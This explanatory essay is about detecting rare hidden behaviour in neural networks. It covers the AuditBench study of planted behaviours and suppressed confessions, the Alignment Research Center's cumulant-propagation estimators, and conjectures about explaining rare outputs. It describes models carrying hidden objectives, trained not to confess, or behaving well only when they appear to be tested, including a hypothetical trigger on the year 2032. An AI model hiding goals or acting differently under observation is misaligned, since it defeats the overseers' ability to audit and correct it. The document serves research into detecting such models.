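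Even for an input fixed in advance, the Gaussian probability of an extreme score is unreliable. A Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 10 in absolute value with probability about 1.5 × 10⁻²³, far below the error the theorems allow. According to *Wide neural networks with general weights*, the best known error rate for Gaussian weights is the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers, up to a constant factor. For ten hidden layers of width 1,000, this sum is 0.01.

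### The deployed model is not a random draw

A developer's choice of which model to deploy changes the population, as it did when the bank chose among five seeds, and it can raise the proportion of hidden objectives. Suppose 1 percent of training runs produce a model with a hidden objective, and the bank deploys only a model that passes a demanding test of good behaviour. Ordinary models pass 20 percent of the time. Models with a hidden objective always pass, because they behave well whenever the test looks like a test. Among the models that pass, the share with a hidden objective is

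0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2)

or about 4.8 percent. A test that such models often fail would lower the share instead. The distribution of initial weights does not determine which of these happens.

Developers also fine-tune models by training them further on new data. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already contain what the model has learned, so the distribution of random initial weights is no longer the appropriate prior. Someone with access to the weights may also have changed them deliberately, and the probability of that depends on the person's intentions and opportunities. Cryptographers have proved that, under stated assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish certain altered models from honestly trained ones.

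### What revealed planted behaviour

In controlled audits, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and then check whether an auditor can find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open language model from Meta, using 14 behaviours that included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, training the model either on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it. At first the models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to, again in two ways. One method only showed the model good evasive answers, while a stronger one also penalised confessions. Using every combination of behaviour, planting method and suppression method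 produced 56 models.

The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After its investigation it made ten guesses at the behaviour, and a separate model judged whether any of them was right. The auditor made 16 attempts at each target with each configuration of tools.

| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
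|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer with a fixed beginning, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Shifting activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all make the target produce text in an unusual format, where its training not to confess may have less effect. Sheshadri and colleagues took one technique, generating the user's next message, from Marks and colleagues (2025). On their own, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat, but they helped once a helper model generated many varied prompts and returned all the results.

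Tools that read or change the target's activations were less successful overall. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. The agent sometimes had the right evidence but failed to use it, because it neglected the tool, could not separate signal from noise, or did not form a hypothesis from what it saw.

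The success rate of 58 percent is encouraging only for behaviours like these, which were much easier to find than a rule that affects one input in a billion. Some, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary replies, and the agent found them by chatting. The others appeared in suitable scenarios, which Sheshadri and colleagues could generate automatically. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned the tools on 12 of the models, which may have inflated the results somewhat.

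None of the 13 configurations used a Gaussian process or any other theory of random networks. The evidence came from the outputs and activations of the model under audit. The benchmark provides its own base rates by counting audits. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 percent of attempts on models trained on documents, under either kind of training against confession. On models trained on conversations, the gain over ordinary chat was modest and largely disappeared with the stronger training. An auditor who doesn't know how a behaviour was trained into a model cannot tell which of these rates applies.

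## Estimating behaviour from one network's weights

A distribution over random networks cannot reveal rare behaviour in the one network that a bank deploys. Gaussian approximations can do more if the auditor applies them to that network's own weights and treats the inputs as random instead. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that works on AI alignment, do this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a feed-forward network in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next.)

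The task is to estimate a network's average output from its weights, for inputs whose columns are independent standard Gaussians. The obvious method is sampling: run the network on N random inputs and average the outputs. If the output has a variance of 1, the mean squared error is 1/N, so 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.01. The researchers instead pass an approximate description of the activations' distribution from layer to layer, without running the network on any input.

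A network with one hidden layer needs no approximation, because each hidden sum is a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs and therefore exactly Gaussian. This gives the formula Σ_j W_j |w_j| / √(2π) used earlier for a ReLU network's average score. In a deeper network, the sums in the second hidden layer combine ReLU outputs, which are not Gaussian, so the approximation starts there.

### Cumulants and how a network changes them

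Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. The third cumulant of three activations is the average product of their deviations from their means. The fourth cumulant of four activations is the average product of their deviations, minus the part that the covariances explain. For a single variable with variance 1, the fourth cumulant equals the kurtosis minus 3. A Gaussian's cumulants beyond the second order are all zero, so these higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. *Cumulant propagation* tracks the cumulants up to a chosen order K and drops most of the rest.

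A weight matrix changes cumulants in a simple way. If z_i = Σ_j W_ij a_j, then

mean(z_i) = Σ_j W_ij mean(a_j)

Cov(z_i, z_k) = Σ_j Σ_l W_ij W_kl Cov(a_j, a_l)

and third-order cumulants follow the same pattern with three weights. This step is exact. In a wide random network it also makes the sums nearly Gaussian, by the central limit theorem. The fourth cumulant of one neuron's sum, for example, is typically of order 1/n, where n is the width.

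The activation function σ is harder to handle, because a nonlinear function mixes the orders. The researchers write σ as a Hermite expansion, a series in the polynomials 1, u, u² − 1, u³ − 3u and so on, where u is the neuron's sum measured in standard deviations from its mean. For a Gaussian u these polynomials are uncorrelated, so cutting off the series gives the best approximation of that degree in mean squared error. If two neurons have jointly Gaussian sums with covariance v, the covariance of their activations is

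c₁d₁v + c₂d₂v²/2 + c₃d₃v³/6 + …

where the c's and d's are the two neurons' Hermite coefficients. For ReLU and sums with mean 0 and variance 1, this is v/4 + 0.08v² + …

In a wide random network, v is typically of order 1/√n for two different neurons. At width 256 that is about 0.06, so the first term is about 0.016 and the second only 0.0003. But if both indices refer to the same neuron, v is the variance of its sum, which is 1 at any width, so the later terms stay large. The first term alone gives an activation variance of 0.25, while the true value is 0.341.

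The algorithm therefore calculates each variance separately, as a one-dimensional integral. The same problem arises at higher orders whenever an index repeats, so the algorithm expands powers of σ as well as σ itself. For odd K, it also tracks one number that summarises the cumulants of order K + 1. When the researchers removed these two corrections, the error stopped falling as the width increased.

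### A small network by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its first hidden layer has two ReLU neurons, whose sums are x₁ and 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. A single ReLU neuron in the second hidden layer subtracts the second activation from the first, and its own activation is the network's output. With K = 2 the calculation runs as follows:

| Stage | Means | Variances | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
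| Inputs | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Sums in the first hidden layer | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.6 |
| Activations in the first hidden layer | 0.399 and 0.399 | 0.341 and 0.341 | 0.6/4 = 0.150 |
| Sum in the second hidden layer | 0 | 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.150 = 0.382 | |
| Output | 0.399 × √0.382 = 0.246 | | |

The exact average is 0.178. With K = 1, which ignores the covariance, the estimate would be 0.329, so the second order removes more than half of the error. Part of the remaining error comes from cutting off the Hermite series. Using the exact covariance of the activations, 0.180, would lower the estimate to 0.227. The rest arises because the sum in the second layer is far from Gaussian. It is exactly zero for the 35 percent of inputs where both first-layer neurons are off. In a wide random network the sum has hundreds of terms with small covariances, and both errors shrink.

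### Cost and accuracy

The researchers prove that tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/n^K. To reach an error of order ε², their fastest version takes time of order n/ε², against n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes

- a fixed depth and a polynomial σ;
- independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/n;
- a target ε² that is at most of order 1/n² and shrinks no faster than some fixed power of the width.

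At width 1,000, for example, reaching a mean squared error of one in a million takes about a million runs of the network. The new method is 1,000 times faster, up to constants that the theorem does not specify.

These constants depend on depth. The researchers conjecture that the error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their experiments roughly agree. Sampling error does not grow with depth.

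They tested the method on random ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover, and compared the estimates with averages over 17 billion samples. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. The factor was between 10 and 100 with four hidden layers, and with eight the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Results for two other activation functions were similar. The method often does worse than sampling when compared by actual running time, because the researchers have not optimised the program.

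### Rare outputs

The method's advantage over sampling is greater when the event is rare. To test this, the researchers replaced the last activation function with a step that returns 1 if the neuron's sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the sum exceeds 3.

The probability that a score exceeds 3 differs between networks. For a standard Gaussian it is about 0.0013, but that figure describes an ensemble of networks. Suppose that, over all applicants, one network's scores have mean −1 and another's have mean 0.5, both with standard deviation 0.8. If both distributions are Gaussian, scores above 3 occur about three times in ten million in the first network and nine times in ten thousand in the second. The mean and standard deviation follow from each network's weights, and third-order cumulants correct the Gaussian estimate of the tail.

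In tests at width 256 with four hidden layers, cumulant propagation used about as much computation as 5,695 samples need. For events 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695, its relative error stayed below 30 percent. With the same computation, sampling finds no such event in 99 of 100 attempts and returns zero, and in the remaining one it returns a probability 100 times too high. Its root-mean-square relative error is 1,000 percent, which is worse than always answering zero. Cumulant propagation remained better than all the alternatives tested down to probabilities of about one in 50 million. Below that, no method did much better than answering zero.

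### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center started a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks. The Center strongly expected the best entries to avoid sampling, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, but the rules allowed any method. AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest, scores each entry by its mean squared error multiplied by a factor that rewards using less computation.

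The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announced the next round, which raised the depth to 32 layers. If the error for K = 3 grows as (L/n)³, going from 4 layers to 32 multiplies it by 512, while sampling remains as accurate as before.

Sampling with well-chosen inputs did better at this depth. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports an entry that runs every network on the same fixed set of inputs, spread evenly over directions. It scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant surveyed the published entries with help from a language model and described several similar ones. The best cumulant method in the survey had about half the error of the Center's own method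 with K = 4 and used roughly 1/200 of the computation, but its error was still 7.94 times that of a fixed set of inputs on the same networks.

The Gaussian-process limit can help to judge such sets of inputs. According to jamesrahenry, one participant used the limit's kernel for 32 layers to prove that one such set of 66,048 inputs is almost optimal. No other fixed set of that size or smaller, with non-negative weights on its inputs, could reduce the error averaged over the ensemble by more than a small fraction of a percent. The participant proved this only after submitting the entry. The estimate for a given network still came from running that network.

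These results count against the Center's expectation for deep networks of moderate width, but they do not contradict its theorem, which concerns fixed depth and growing width. The final round moved toward that setting, using networks with width 1,024 and 16 layers. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), took a weighted average of the two approaches, with 0.75 on covariance propagation and 0.25 on sampling, and reported a public score about 25 percent below its baseline. AIcrowd scheduled the final ranking, based on new networks, for October 2026.

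### Why training breaks the method

The accuracy guarantee applies to the average over random weights. If the mean squared error over the ensemble is ε², at most 1 percent of random networks can have a squared error above 100ε². The bank's trained network could be among the exceptions, because training selected its weights for a purpose.

Suppose three signals in a network each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a neuron in the next layer responds exactly when all three are +1. If the signals are independent, the neuron responds to one input in eight. If training has made the third signal the product of the first two, it responds to one in four. If the third is minus that product, it never responds. The means and covariances are the same in all three cases, so an algorithm with K = 2 gives the same estimate for each.

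Here K = 3 would reveal the difference. But if there are ten signals and the last is the product of the other nine, every cumulant below the tenth order is the same as for independent signals. At width 256, a full table of tenth-order cumulants has about 10²⁴ entries. Such dependencies are negligible in random networks, but training can create them.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, which training selected, plus a random remainder. Their *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes giving the algorithm "advice" about which higher-order cumulants to track. In the example above, the advice would be that the tenth signal is the product of the others, and the algorithm could then track one tenth-order cumulant instead of 10²⁴. The advice would start empty, because the network starts random, and each training step would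 update the advice.

Watching the training may be necessary as well as convenient. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing practical beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, an auditor could not recover its structure from the finished weights alone, but might still have it from a record of how it arose during training.

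Progress on trained networks is limited. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* studies a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained. Cumulant propagation is unlikely to work even there, because the largest cumulants need not be those of low order. The researchers instead expanded the network's function in Hermite polynomials of the input and supplied the coefficients as advice. They could then calculate the estimate by brute force if the hidden layer was vastly wider than the input, but they had not found an efficient method for less extreme widths. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which advice about structure is needed, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

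*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments with several ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs in transformer language models with one to four layers. These models are far closer than random networks to the ones auditors examine, but they are still tiny.

### The matching sampling principle

The Center's confidence that such advice exists rests on a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. Under this conjecture, every network architecture has an algorithm that estimates a network's average output at least as well as sampling does, given a suitable explanation of that network. The explanation must be no longer than a constant times the length of the list of weights. For any tolerance ε, the algorithm must take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and its mean squared error must be no larger than that of 1/ε² samples.

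Two further conditions prevent trivial solutions. The algorithm has to estimate the average output in many randomly chosen contexts, too many for the explanation to list, because otherwise the explanation could just contain the answers. The algorithm also has to be *mechanistic*. The researchers have not formally defined this, but the idea is that the algorithm must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. For example, suppose a network returns 1 on 100 random inputs, and nothing known about its structure suggests an average other than zero. Sampling would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic algorithm would count only the 100 inputs it checked, and its estimate would stay close to zero until it received an explanation of why the network returns 1.

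Researchers at the Alignment Research Center support the principle with the example of a circuit that has 100 input bits. A rough calculation predicts that it returns 1 on 50 percent of inputs, but the true figure is 49 percent. Sampling detects the difference after about 10,000 runs. A difference this large must have a cause, which might be that only the first ten bits affect the output. Given that explanation, the algorithm can get the exact answer in fewer runs by checking all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

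The argument is plausible for this circuit, but it assumes that every such cause has a short explanation that an algorithm can use. An audit also requires finding that explanation, so a stronger version of the principle adds that a second algorithm can build the explanation alongside training, in time proportional to the training time. Nobody has proved either version in general.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

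A related conjecture deals only with the assumption that unusual behaviour always has a short explanation. Its original version concerns random reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits without losing information. The property in question is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and each produces such an output with probability of about 2^(−n). If the outputs were independent, the property would hold with probability of about e^(−2^n), which is below 10^(−400) for n = 10. According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that accepts some short explanation for every circuit with the property, but accepts none for 99 percent of random circuits.

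Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of this conjecture for neural networks. Using an approximation for large widths, they first show that a deep random network with suitably scaled weights has nearly independent outputs on different inputs exactly when its activation function σ is nonlinear and has mean zero for a standard Gaussian input. The hyperbolic tangent satisfies this condition. ReLU does not, which is why the correlation in the earlier example rose towards 1 with depth. Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU makes it satisfy the condition.

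Their conjecture then concerns random networks with n inputs, n outputs and the hyperbolic tangent. It requires a rare property, and the one it uses, that no input of +1s and −1s makes every output negative, is not rare as stated. There are 2^n such inputs, and each makes every output negative with probability 2^(−n), so on average one input does. With independent outputs, about 37 percent of networks would have no such input, and no checking program can accept all of these while rejecting 99 percent of networks. The conjecture needs a rarer property, for example that no input makes the first half of the outputs all negative.

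That repair does not change the question. If a conjecture of this kind is true, it would be evidence that very unlikely behaviour leaves a structure in the weights that someone can identify and check. Otherwise, some networks may behave in extraordinary ways for no reason an auditor could verify. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether such a conjecture is true.

### What success would give an auditor

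Suppose the bank's network has a hidden rule that approves any application meeting three conditions. Each condition holds independently for one application in a thousand, so the rule applies to one in a billion, which is too rare for random tests to find in practice. An auditor who knew the rule's structure could estimate how often each condition holds and multiply the three estimates. With 100,000 applications, each estimate would have an error of about 10 percent. *Competing with sampling* uses a similar example, with three conditions that each hold once in a million cases.

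A method that worked on trained networks could estimate such a probability even if the auditor never saw the behaviour. This matters most for a model that behaves well whenever it might be under test. Hilton gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The Center also hopes to train models to reduce the estimated probability of catastrophe, which could correct failures that never occurred during training.

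The auditor would still have to supply a definition of the bad outcome precise enough for a program to apply, and a description of the inputs the model will receive. Such a definition is easy to write for a wrongly approved loan but hard for an attempt to undermine human control. Users' requests do not follow a Gaussian distribution, and developers know them only through examples. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center consider it safe to learn about the inputs from samples, since nobody has optimised them to deceive an auditor, but they have done little work on this part of the problem.

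The result would also be a probability rather than an account of the model's features or reasons. The explanation the algorithm uses could be as large as the network and as hard for a person to read. The bank could learn from the result that the model sometimes approves loans it should refuse, without Ms A learning why it refused hers.

The published method does not extend to frontier models. Its guarantees cover fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, and the paper's experiments use networks with a width of at most 256 and up to 12 hidden layers. Language models also have attention layers and learn from text, but the main obstacle is that their weights are trained. The Alignment Research Center says designing good estimators for trained networks is challenging "even for tiny models".
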